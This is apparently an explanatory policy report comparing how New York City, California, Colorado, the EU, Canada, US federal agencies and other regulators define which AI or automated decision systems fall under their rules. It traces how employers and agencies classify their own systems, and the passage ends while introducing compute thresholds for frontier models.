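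Because of this wording, two employers can rent the same model and have different legal duties if one gives the model's scores more weight. Someone who applies to both might be protected by an audit at only one, and be unable to tell why.

The research team and Consumer Reports wrote to the employers, and of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. This is the most direct evidence that how employers interpret the law's scope matters, but it does not show how many of the 23 used hiring software. One company that replied had stopped using such tools for New York jobs but used them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that other firms had reacted the same way, even though the city was not enforcing the law. Another employer published an audit with a disclaimer that, in its opinion, the law did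 not cover its tool.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Either the tools in use were mostly fair by this measure or employers with poor results did not publish them. Auditors interviewed for a companion study favored the second explanation. Several said that clients had paid for audits of tools within the law's scope and then declined to post the audits, which is illegal under any definition.

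The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not represent shops or warehouses. The law was also only a few months old at the time. But audits were still rare a year later. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) searched for public audit reports up to early November 2024 and found 44, covering 116 audits. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits among them.

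### Wording or weak enforcement?

The New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, examined New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors called the city's system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They reviewed the same 32 companies that the city had reviewed and found at least 17 possible violations, while the city had found one problem.

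The 17 possible violations involved employers that had treated the law as applying to them, so they don't show that the narrow definition let employers avoid the law. As Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits. The possible violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting, and a broader definition would not have helped the department notice any of them.

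The department relied on complaints to start investigations but received very few. Applicants were unlikely to file many, since they can't see how an employer weighs a score. When the auditors phoned the city's 311 line to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

Whether a tool is covered depends on both the wording of the rule and how it is enforced. Cunningham and Witt (2026), in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*, note that the department had limited technical expertise but did not consistently use the help available from the city's technology office when deciding whether tools were covered. Better technical help would solve only part of the problem, because an engineer can establish whether C uses machine learning, but only interviews and hiring records can show whether a recruiter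 gives its score more weight than anything else. The same rule would therefore work better under an agency that inspected employers, although even a perfect inspector could not act on some influential tools because the rule does not cover them. Nobody has measured how many employers use tools the rule covers and how many use influential tools it does not.

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to use interviews and tool demonstrations, but declined to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints or to study why there were so few complaints.

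The city has tightened enforcement in 2026 without changing the definition. In August, the department's page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still showed the original rule. The City Council passed *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders research into how these tools affect employees. According to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division. He has also made algorithmic decision-making an early priority, the article reports. If his department starts examining employers that have posted nothing, it could produce the first good evidence of how much the wording itself leaves out.

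### Supervised cars in California

California's rules on self-driving cars raise the same problem, with a driver in place of the recruiter. The state's Vehicle Code defines autonomous technology as technology that can drive a vehicle "without the active physical control or monitoring by a human operator". Companies that test such cars on public roads need a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles. Permit holders must report collisions and file an annual report of the times the technology failed or a test driver had to take over.

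On 14 December 2016, Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos without a permit. Each car had an Uber employee behind the wheel. Uber argued that the cars were not autonomous vehicles because they could not yet drive without someone monitoring them. It compared them to Teslas running Autopilot, which needed no permit. The argument had some support in the text of the definition, which depends on what the technology can do.

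The DMV's chief counsel wrote to Uber the same day and told it to stop until it had a permit, as 20 other companies already did. The rest of the statute supported the DMV's position, because it requires the driver of a test car to sit in the driver's seat, monitor the vehicle and be ready to take over. If a monitoring driver took a car outside the definition, the rules for supervised testing would apply to almost nothing. A week later the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars. Uber moved them to Arizona, which had no such permit requirement, and got a California permit in March 2017.

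In March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's operator had been looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Uber had argued that its cars fell outside California's definition because a human monitored them, but the operator in Tempe was not monitoring the car. Even so, a Californian permit might not have prevented the crash.

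The DMV accepted that human supervision kept Tesla's software outside the scope of its autonomous-vehicle regulations. Since 2018, those regulations have used a scale from the engineering association SAE International. At Level 2, the software steers and controls speed while a human supervises constantly. From Level 3 upwards, the software does all the driving, at least under some conditions, and only these levels count as autonomous. In letters to the DMV, Tesla classified its "Full Self-Driving" software as Level 2, even though it could turn at junctions and drive through city streets. Customers could therefore use it on public roads without the reporting that applies to test fleets.

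In January 2022, after videos of dangerous driving and the opening of federal investigations, the DMV told a state senator that it was reconsidering this position. That July, it brought a formal case over advertising instead, accusing Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". In December 2025, the DMV adopted a judge's finding against the company and ordered a 30-day suspension of its licence to sell cars, but gave it time to change its marketing. The DMV announced in February 2026 that Tesla had done so, and the suspension did not take effect. The case changed what Tesla may call the software but not its classification as driver assistance.

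Uber and Tesla both had a human in the driver's seat, so supervision alone does not explain why only Uber needed a permit. Uber was testing technology meant to work without a driver, while Tesla told the regulator that its feature was designed for supervised use. The classification therefore depends heavily on how the maker describes its design. Since 2021, the federal road safety regulator has filled part of this gap in oversight by requiring manufacturers to report certain crashes that involve Level 2 systems.

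### How much influence is enough?

Colorado tried a broader test in SB 24-205, its 2024 statute on high-risk AI. The statute covered systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or housing. An AI system's output was a substantial factor if it helped make the decision and could alter the outcome.

Unlike New York's test, the last condition does not rank the criteria. Suppose an employer interviews everyone who gets at least 70 points out of 100, and C's score supplies at most 20 of them. If an applicant has 60 points from the other criteria, C's score determines whether they get an interview. Colorado's test therefore covers C even if another criterion carries more weight, which would put C outside New York's test. The drawback is that Colorado's test is broad, since almost any score an employer uses can change the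 result in a close case. Colorado also exempted systems that perform a narrow procedural task. Legislators postponed the statute from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189.

Connecticut also uses the phrase "substantial factor" in SB 5, a 2026 statute whose rules on employment tools take effect in October 2027. According to Cunningham and Witt, the output must be a substantial factor that materially influences an employment decision. The duties are lighter than New York's, because employers must tell applicants and employees about the tool and the data it uses but do not need a bias audit. Illinois sets no threshold of influence. Since January 2026, employers there commit a civil rights violation if their use of AI in employment decisions has a discriminatory effect, or if they do not notify employees of that use. The state has postponed its detailed rules on notice.

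California's privacy regulator moved in the opposite direction from these states. Its formal draft of November 2024 covered technology that replaced human decision-making or "substantially facilitated" it, meaning the output was a key factor in a human's decision. Businesses objected to the draft's cost and breadth. The final regulations, which the state approved in September 2025, cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning the business uses the output to decide without human involvement.

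The regulator counts human review only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves C's shortlist without reading it does not meet these requirements, so C is covered. C is not covered if a trained recruiter reads every application and is free to disagree with it, even if C's score influences the decision more than anything else in the file.

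California's final definition is therefore narrower than New York's about influence but requires more of the reviewer. It gives businesses a reason to employ people who understand the software, which benefits applicants, but it helps little if those people have the authority to disagree and rarely use it. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions have until January 2027 to comply.

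### Preparatory tasks and safety components in the EU

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, so C starts inside the high-risk category. Article 6(3) lets a listed system out if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

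- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a human has already completed;
- it detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment;
- it performs a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will perform at work.

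The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the exemption for "preparatory" tasks narrowly. A broad interpretation could have exempted many more tools, because almost any score can be described as preparation for a human's choice. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that, under the draft, pointing a person to relevant data can be preparatory, but a specific recommendation or evaluation plays a "decisive role" and falls outside the exemption. A tool that finds a résumé's qualifications section might therefore be exempt, but a tool that rates the qualifications would not be.

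The Commission's recruitment examples follow the same principle. Software that writes a job description from requirements a human chose may be exempt, but software that chooses the requirements is high-risk. A checker for discriminatory wording in job advertisements is not high-risk. An automated matching and ranking tool is high-risk if its scores are the primary input to the decision. This last example seems to imply that a ranker whose scores are secondary could avoid being high-risk, which is hard to reconcile with the statement that a specific evaluation is decisive. The difficulty hardly matters for C, because scoring applicants on their likely fit is profiling.

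Unlike New York, the EU first considers the provider's intended use for the system, as shown in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. C therefore normally has the same classification at every employer that uses it as intended, however closely each recruiter looks at the score. A provider that relies on the exemption must still register its system in an EU database, so outsiders can at least find out that the system exists. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 regulation that amends the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules for employment until 2 December 2027.

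The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product such as a toy or a medical device. Under the new definition, functions that only assist users or optimise performance are not automatically high-risk if their failure would not endanger health or safety. For example, an AI function that makes a toy robot's replies livelier no longer risks being classed as a safety component, but one that stops the robot's motor when a child's finger gets too close still is.

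This exclusion has a better safeguard than one based on human supervision alone, because a function that assists a person is out of scope only if its failure would also be harmless. Driver-assistance software would not pass that test, although the AI Act mostly leaves cars to separate vehicle legislation. The change does not affect C, which is on the list of high-risk uses and is not part of a product's safety equipment.

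### System C under each test

The table compares two ways of using C. In the first, the recruiter approves C's shortlist without reading the applications. In the second, a trained recruiter with authority to disagree reads every application and gives the score the same weight as experience and the cover letter.

| Test | Shortlist approved unread | Every application read, equal weights |
|---|---|---|
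| New York City statute, on its ordinary meaning | Covered | Probably covered |
| New York City rule, 2023 | Covered | Not covered, unless the score overrules other conclusions |
| Colorado, 2024 | Covered | Covered if the score can change the outcome |
| Connecticut SB 5 | Covered | Probably covered |
| Illinois | Covered | Covered |
| California privacy draft, 2024 | Covered | Covered if the score is a key factor |
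| California privacy rules, final | Covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Covered | Covered |

As written, every test covers the case where a recruiter approves the list without reading it. But an employer is unlikely to describe its process that way, and in New York and under California's final rules, its description of what the recruiter does can decide whether C is covered. Coverage in Illinois and the EU doesn't depend on that description, but employers there have duties even when their recruiters barely glance at the score.

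## What happens when organisations classify their own systems?

Much like New York employers, government agencies classify their own systems. They do this when they fill in inventories of the automated tools they use. California has compiled such an inventory twice under the same statute, listing no high-risk systems the first time and eight the second.

### From none to eight in California

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, requires California's Department of Technology to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk automated decision systems" that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. The law defines an automated decision system as a computational process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI. The process must produce a simplified output, such as a score, that assists or replaces human discretionary decisions,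 and it must materially affect people. The definition excludes spam filters, firewalls, calculators, databases and a few similar tools. An automated decision system is high-risk if it assists or replaces decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, including on access to housing, education, jobs, credit or health care, or in criminal justice.

Because the definition includes the word "assist", it covers system C, the résumé ranker, even at an agency where a recruiter reads every application. The California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision Systems Data Collection*, a set of answers to agencies' questions, includes a very similar system among its examples.

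The California Department of Technology published the first inventory in January 2025 as *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). It had emailed 204 agencies and received 198 replies, none of which reported a high-risk system.

CalMatters, a news organisation, found this hard to believe. The state's corrections department had told the Department of Technology that it used no high-risk automation, although it used COMPAS, which scores incarcerated people. The Employment Development Department, which pays unemployment benefits, also reported none. At the end of 2020 it had paused payments to 1.1 million people after Thomson Reuters software gave claimants fraud scores, and the state later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. The employment department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, so its answer may have been correct.

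Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that agencies interpret the law themselves and that he knew only what they reported. In its guidance, his department advises agencies that need help interpreting the statute to contact their own legal counsel.

The second inventory, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* for 2025, lists eight systems from four agencies.

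| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores needs such as drug treatment and recommends a rehabilitation plan | In use |
| California Static Risk Assessment | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Scores the risk of a felony arrest within three years of release | In use |
| Parole Violation and Disposition Tracking System | Corrections and Rehabilitation | Recommends responses to parole violations and whether to end parole | In use |
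| Proctorio | California State University | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
| Turnitin AI writing detector | California State University | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Thomson Reuters fraud detector | Employment Development Department | Sorts unemployment claims by risk of fraud | In use |
| Cannabis Product Image Analyzer | Department of Cannabis Control | Checks whether packaging may attract children | In development |
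| Customised GPT for job applications | California State University | Helped identify applicants with the minimum qualifications | Discontinued |

The entries contain details that matter to the people affected. Someone with the top score of 5 on the static risk assessment cannot join the state's community reentry programs and gets "High Control" supervision on parole. The corrections department cannot change an automated score, so people must appeal to the county that reported the criminal record. The university notes that outside studies have found false positives in AI writing detection, especially for non-native English speakers. Listing these systems in the inventory does not restrict them, but it does give legislators information that was missing from the first inventory.

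### Why the count changed

Both reports quote the same definition of a high-risk system, so the statute's wording does not explain the change. The department changed how it handled agencies' answers. In the first year, it sent out a form and reminders. In the second, it also asked follow-up questions about each system that an agency had reported as high-risk, such as whether the relevant features were switched on and whom they affected, and then met the agency to discuss the answers. The department credits this more thorough evaluation for the longer list, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI*, a CalMatters story.

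That can only be part of the explanation. The department interviewed agencies that had already reported a high-risk system, so the interviews better explain why some systems came off the list than why others were added. Corrections officials had to enter COMPAS in the survey before anyone questioned them about it. They may have reported it because they read the instructions more carefully, took different legal advice or reacted to the publicity about the first inventory.

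Some of the eight systems may also be new. A California State University campus was developing the job-application tool in the spring of 2025, after the first inventory had come out. COMPAS allows the clearest comparison because, according to KPBS, the corrections department had used it for at least a decade. The agency reported nothing at first, then classified COMPAS as high-risk a year later, although the statutory definition hadn't changed. This is good evidence that the agency's judgment, as well as the definition's wording, determined what legislators were told. It isn't evidence that officials concealed anything, and it doesn't show how many state systems meet the definition.

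The second list may still be incomplete. Of the 175 agencies that submitted surveys, four ended up with systems on the list and six withdrew their entries. The other 165 reported none, and the department describes no interviews with them. Its checks could therefore remove systems that agencies had included by mistake, but were much less likely to find systems that agencies had wrongly left out. New York City had the same problem when it enforced Local Law 144 by reviewing employers that had already published audits.

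One of the follow-up questions also raises doubt about how broadly the department reads "assist". The question is whether an agency used a simplified output for "immediate decision making" or a more complex one within a longer review. The statute requires a simplified output but doesn't specify how quickly a decision must follow. If a longer review were enough to exclude a system, California's test would be closer to New York's narrower one. A longer review does not seem to have excluded the fraud detector, which stayed on the list although the employment department describes its output as one of many factors.

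### The entries that agencies withdrew

Six agencies reported seven high-risk systems and then changed their answers:

- Caltrans, the transportation department, withdrew Traffic Mobility Insights and Vulnerable Roadside Users, which inform research on transportation;
- the California Institute for Regenerative Medicine withdrew SentinelOne, a cybersecurity tool;
- the California Science Center withdrew Avigilon Control Center, whose automated-decision features it had disabled;
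- the Department of Finance withdrew software for analysing bills in the legislature;
- the Department of Rehabilitation withdrew a system called Case Services Data Analytics and Modeling;
- the Department of Health Care Access and Information withdrew its funding portal.

The Department of Technology agreed with every withdrawal. Most of them look right, since traffic research doesn't involve decisions about particular drivers and nobody is assisted by a feature that has been disabled.

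The last two are harder to assess. The Department of Rehabilitation said that its system only compiled data, which the statute excludes, but the system's name refers to two of the techniques that the statute includes. The health agency said that its portal used no machine learning, statistical modeling, AI or data analytics "in determining eligibility". This suggests that the portal helps determine who is eligible for funding, but by fixed rules, as system A does with benefits. The agency also said that the portal had no material effect on people, which may also put it outside the definition. But if the technique was the deciding factor, the agency classified its system correctly and the definition kept it off the list.

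The published explanations are too short to check. The Department of Finance, the Science Center and the medical institute all wrote, in almost the same words, that no person was materially affected and no simplified output assisted a decision. The Department of Finance did not describe what its software does.

### Tax systems and excluded bodies

In its second report, the California Department of Technology notes that high-risk systems might affect areas outside the six listed in the statute, and gives "tax-related" systems as an example. A tax agency could conclude from this that it need not report software that selects returns for audit. But the statute introduces the six areas with the word "including", which normally means that a list is not complete. Two agencies read it that way. The employment department reported its fraud detector under "unemployment insurance", and the cannabis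 regulator reported an effect on business licensees. It is hard to see why a system that can delay a tax refund should not count if one that can delay an unemployment payment does.

Both of the state's main tax agencies were required to respond, and neither has a system on the list. The remark is a description, not a ruling, and the report contains no evidence that a tax agency left out a system because of it.

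The statute also limits which organisations have to report. It excludes the courts, the Legislature and the University of California, and CalMatters notes that it does not cover local governments or school districts. California State University therefore has to report a tool that checks students' essays for AI writing, but a high school using the same tool does not.

The number of high-risk systems the state has also affects what legislators think regulation would cost. Before the first inventory, legislative staff estimated that a bill requiring agencies to assess the risks of systems behind "consequential decisions" would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. A person familiar with the staff's analyses told CalMatters that the estimate and the empty inventory could not both be right. Porat could not fully explain the difference, but suggested that the estimates might have included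 systems that agencies were only considering.

### Canada's Chinook

Canada's rules on automated decisions are broader than California's because they do not depend on the technique a system uses. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires a federal department to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses an automated decision system, and to publish the results.

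The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* sets five conditions for the directive to apply to a system. A department that the directive covers must be using the system, and must have developed or bought it after 1 April 2020 or significantly modified it since. The system must be in production, not just being tested. It must contribute to an administrative decision, one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. It must also replace or assist human judgment.

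A program with hand-written rules can meet these conditions. The guide excludes such a program only if it does something like automate a calculation or apply a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18. System A would fall outside the directive if its rules only repeated the benefits legislation, but inside it if officials had used their own judgment to write them. As in California, tax is not covered, because the Canada Revenue Agency's own statute exempts the agency.

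Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) uses a tool called Chinook to process applications for temporary residence. IRCC's *Chinook Development and Implementation in Decision-Making* (2024) describes it as a Microsoft Excel tool that gathers information from the main case system into a more convenient view. Officers can also add keywords that flag a risk or an application that needs a quick answer because of a wedding. A sample study in December 2020 found efficiency gains of 18–30%.

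IRCC says that Chinook contains no AI or decision-making algorithm, and that an officer makes every decision. The Logic's *Internal IRCC tool to speed processing of immigration applications raises concerns* reported that the department denied Chinook was a decision-making tool even though it had a "decision-maker module".

Despite these facts, the directive seems to cover Chinook's function. It applies to systems without AI and to decisions that an officer makes with a system's help. According to the Government of Canada guide, a system can partially automate a decision just by providing information to the officer, and the guide's examples of systems in scope include a tool that presents information from several sources.

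IRCC would have a better argument if Chinook predated April 2020 and had not been significantly modified since. The department has been moving the tool from Excel to the cloud. Under the guide, moving a system to new hosting without other changes does not bring it into scope, but a rebuild with new analytical functions would. The department could also argue that Chinook only rearranges records from one database, although the keywords make that less convincing.

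After recommendations from a parliamentary committee, IRCC agreed to carry out an Algorithmic Impact Assessment of Chinook. Its February 2024 briefing still gave autumn 2023 as the expected completion date. The department had published seven such assessments by December 2023, according to its *Q-1772* (2023).

Canadian courts have considered Chinook while reviewing individual refusals, but they did not rule on whether the directive covers it. *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* (Karas and Asadi, 2026) describes the main cases. In *Haghshenas* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that AI had helped make the decision. The Federal Court found that an officer had made the decision, and held that its reasonableness did not depend on whether AI was involved. In *Safarian* (2023), the officer's notes were mostly standard phrases that seemed to come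 from Chinook, but the court set aside the study permit refusal because its reasons were illogical.

In *Mehrara* (2024), the court again set aside a refusal without finding that Chinook had caused the error, but it warned that systematically deleting the material such tools generate may not be best practice. Deletion matters because applicants who object to the tool must connect it to a specific error in their own case, as Karas and Asadi explain. An impact assessment would examine the tool before it affected anyone, instead of leaving that work to rejected applicants.

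Immigration lawyers at Bellissimo Law Group (2026) argue that the test should be whether a tool influences an officer's reasoning, not whether it meets a technical definition of AI. The directive already uses a similar test. Chinook's case suggests that a broad definition has little effect if the department applying it can use a narrower test instead.

### "High-impact" AI in the US government

US federal agencies also list their uses of AI each year and decide which are "high-impact", a label from a 2025 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office. According to the law-firm summary *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, the label applies when an AI output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, civil rights, health, or access to jobs and credit. For these uses,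 agencies must test the AI before deployment and assess its impact, among other duties described in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*.

"Principal basis" is a narrower test than California's "assist". If a federal recruiter gives C's score the same weight as experience and a cover letter, the agency can plausibly say that the score is not a principal basis for the decision. The Federation of American Scientists found the same phrase in the Biden administration's earlier definition of "rights-impacting" AI, one of two labels that "high-impact" replaced.

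OMB limits agencies' freedom by presuming that certain uses, including some in hiring, are high-impact. An agency can still decide that such a use does not meet the definition, but an official must then notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, according to OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*. This is a better safeguard than California had in its first year, because somebody has to write down the decision and send it to a named official, although that official works for the same agency.

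The 2025 federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). An unofficial tally, AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, counts 445 of the 2025 uses, or about 12%, as high-impact. It also shows that most of the safeguard fields were blank. A blank field may mean that the safeguard does not exist, or only that nobody recorded it.

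Part of the increase may come from better reporting. FedScoop asked Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution whether agencies were using more AI or reporting it better, and she replied, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA listed 425 uses, a rise of about 2,260%, which implies that it had listed only about 18 the year before. Its rise accounts for more than a fifth of the government-wide increase. FedScoop also found large differences between agencies in how many high-impact uses they disclosed. Some difference is expected, since a benefits office makes more decisions about individuals than a space agency does, but readers cannot tell from the totals how much reflects real differences in use and how much comes from agencies interpreting "principal basis" differently.

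OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it impracticable to report every use of AI in off-the-shelf commercial software. Agencies instead certify on a form that such uses exist, and list one individually only if it is high-impact. This saves a lot of pointless work, since few people need a public record of every office with a grammar checker. But an agency has to recognise a high-impact use before the public can see it. Suppose a personnel office buys an HR package and later switches on a feature that ranks applicants. The feature will appear in the inventory only if somebody notices the change and decides that the ranking is a principal basis for hiring.

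### Registers that agencies may leave empty

Some European governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Several of these registers are voluntary, so an organisation can leave out a system without having to argue that the system falls outside the definition.

Germany has no comprehensive national register. Its closest equivalent is the Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten ("marketplace of AI possibilities"), which the federal government launched in January 2025 with 46 working systems. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026) report in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* that it had 115 by May 2026. They compared what an outsider could learn from the site with a published proposal for a national register. The site has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system they analysed, with no public explanation. They conclude that the site mainly helps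 government offices share experience. They could not measure how many systems were missing, because there is no complete list to compare the site with.

Peljto and colleagues review research from elsewhere in Europe with similar findings. Cath and Jansen (2022) found that the early registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki covered mostly uncontroversial municipal uses and left out sensitive areas such as welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. Nieuwenhuizen (2024) found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing, and that only 5% of the country's entries included an assessment of fundamental rights.

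Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks, a benefit that the published entries do not show. California's second inventory may have had a similar effect, since the Science Center confirmed with its managers that the automated features were off and that nobody planned to enable them. So a register can improve an agency's own practice even if outsiders cannot rely on it to be complete.

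Even when registration is compulsory, organisations still have to interpret the definition of AI to decide which systems to enter. The UK made its register mandatory for central government departments in 2024, and the EU's AI Act requires a public database of high-risk systems. A national register that adopts the Act's definition of AI would leave out rule-based eligibility systems, even if agencies filled it in diligently. The EU database will also keep entries on law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a non-public section. One proposal in this literature would make agencies justify missing information instead of leaving the field empty, which would at least help readers tell whether an agency had considered the question and answered "no" or had not answered it.

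### How accurately do people classify systems?

An organisation may misclassify a system because it wants to avoid a duty or because its staff find the rules hard to apply. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how 78 employees of one company with more than 100,000 staff classified AI systems under the AI Act. They turned the Act's rules into an online questionnaire, with questions such as whether a tool was an AI system, whether its use was prohibited and whether it was on the high-risk list. They watched 11 people apply it to real projects, then had another 67 use it alone.

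Several participants misclassified their systems. Some could not tell at the first step whether their tool was an "AI system". Others were unsure what counted as a "safety component", which the Act defines differently from the EU's machinery rules. On the questions about prohibited practices, several people considered how somebody might misuse the tool instead of what it was for. That mistake could make a system seem riskier than it is under the Act, so errors do not always favour the company.

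The hardest question was whether the AI system is part of a product that needs an outside safety assessment under one of 20 EU product laws, which can make the system high-risk. To answer correctly, an engineer has to know which law covers the product and when that law requires an assessment. Of the 67 people who worked alone, 21 reported difficulty with at least one question, and nine of them named this one.

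Schnitzer and colleagues do not give an error rate, so the study cannot show how often companies get the answer wrong. In a later survey, half of the first group's responses expressed confidence in using the questionnaire without help, but this does not show that they would use it correctly. The employees also worked without the legal department that a company of this size could consult, so the results are more relevant to small firms than to how this company would classify a product before selling it. The researchers collected the data before the Commission published its guidelines on the definition of AI, although those would not have helped with the product laws.

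The participants looked most often at definitions and worked examples, and links to the text of the Act helped them least. Only 9% of the larger group opened an expert's contact details, but users rated access to an expert very highly. The researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified examples. Examples would help most with common products and less with systems whose purpose is still changing, which participants also found difficult to classify.

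Software can do part of this work. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) tested an AI tool that looks up relevant passages of the Act before it assigns a described system to a risk level. Of the systems the tool labelled high-risk, 82% were high-risk (precision), and it found 88% of all the high-risk systems (recall). Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was 0.85.

These numbers are not comparable with the employees' performance, because the tool and the employees did not classify the same cases. The tool also received a description of each system's role, field, input data and intended use, whereas in the company study, deciding what to put in such a description was a large part of the problem.

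### Certificates, bank models and software that staff build

Most companies that use AI do not have to publish an inventory of their systems, but they may seek certification, answer to a sector regulator or have their own policy. In each case, the company helps decide which of its systems count as AI.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks an organisation uses to manage AI. The organisation itself decides and documents the boundaries of this management system, and an outside auditor can then certify that what lies inside them meets the standard.

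Suppose a retailer draws the boundary around its customer-service chatbot. The certificate covers how the retailer manages the chatbot but not how its personnel office uses system C. It doesn't establish that the chatbot gives correct answers, because the standard concerns management, not product performance. With a flexible boundary, a company can sensibly introduce new controls in one division and expand later. But a customer who reads only that the retailer is certified could easily assume that the certificate covers the whole business.

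Banks have been deciding what counts as a model for much longer. In 2011 guidance, two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, defined a model as a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic, financial or mathematical techniques to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". They expected banks to keep an inventory of their models and have them validated by people independent of the developers. Bank examiners can inspect that work, so the bank's own classification is not necessarily final.

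System B, the credit score, clearly meets this definition. Generative AI fits it less well. A language model produces a quantitative estimate when a bank uses it to estimate a borrower's probability of default, but it produces text when the bank uses it to draft a letter. A summary of a loan application is harder to classify. It contains no estimate, but it could change the loan officer's decision if it leaves out a borrower's second income. Canada's directive would cover such a summary if a federal department used it to determine eligibility for a program.

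A company's internal policy has to cover both AI features in purchased software and tools that employees build themselves. OMB's approach to purchased software would suit many companies because it requires individual records only for uses with serious effects. It works only if someone reviews a product again when the supplier adds a feature or a department finds a new use for the product.

Tools that employees build are harder to track, because the company may have approved the underlying product for something else. California's state government is about to have this problem on a large scale with Poppy, an assistant that KPBS says state employees can use to draft documents, research policy or build their own AI tools. Poppy is not in the high-risk inventory, and a general drafting assistant probably should not be. But an employee could use it to build a tool that screens benefit applicants,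 which would meet the definition even though Poppy does not.

California State University's entries show that an organisation can make this distinction. The inventory does not mention the university's contract with OpenAI for a version of ChatGPT, but it includes a customised GPT that one campus developed to review job applications. The university reported that tool even though it was only a proof of concept that the campus had already abandoned.

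## Which models count as frontier models?

Laws on the most capable AI models start from the number of operations used to train a model. The threshold is 10^26 in California, New York and Illinois, and 10^25 for the EU's presumption of systemic risk. This leaves less to judgment than California's inventory, which state agencies could fill in only after deciding what it means for software to "assist" a decision.

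### Why legislators count training operations

The state laws target disasters. SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

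Ideally a law would cover exactly the models that could do these things. Legislators settled for compute partly because developers know it before training starts. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold leaves out most universities and small firms without naming them. And more compute has generally produced better models. *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, calls compute a useful proxy for capability because scores on standard tests rise with it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a critique of these thresholds, accepts that they made sense when a few very long computations at a few large laboratories defined the frontier.

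The 10^26 threshold comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required developers to report on models above it. No model on the market had reached it at the time. The order has since been revoked, but the states kept the threshold. Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, a think-tank article from August 2026, finds no strong technical basis for either the American or the European threshold.

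### How to estimate training compute

For most language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, often a short word or part of a longer one. For each token, the model uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition to make its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six.

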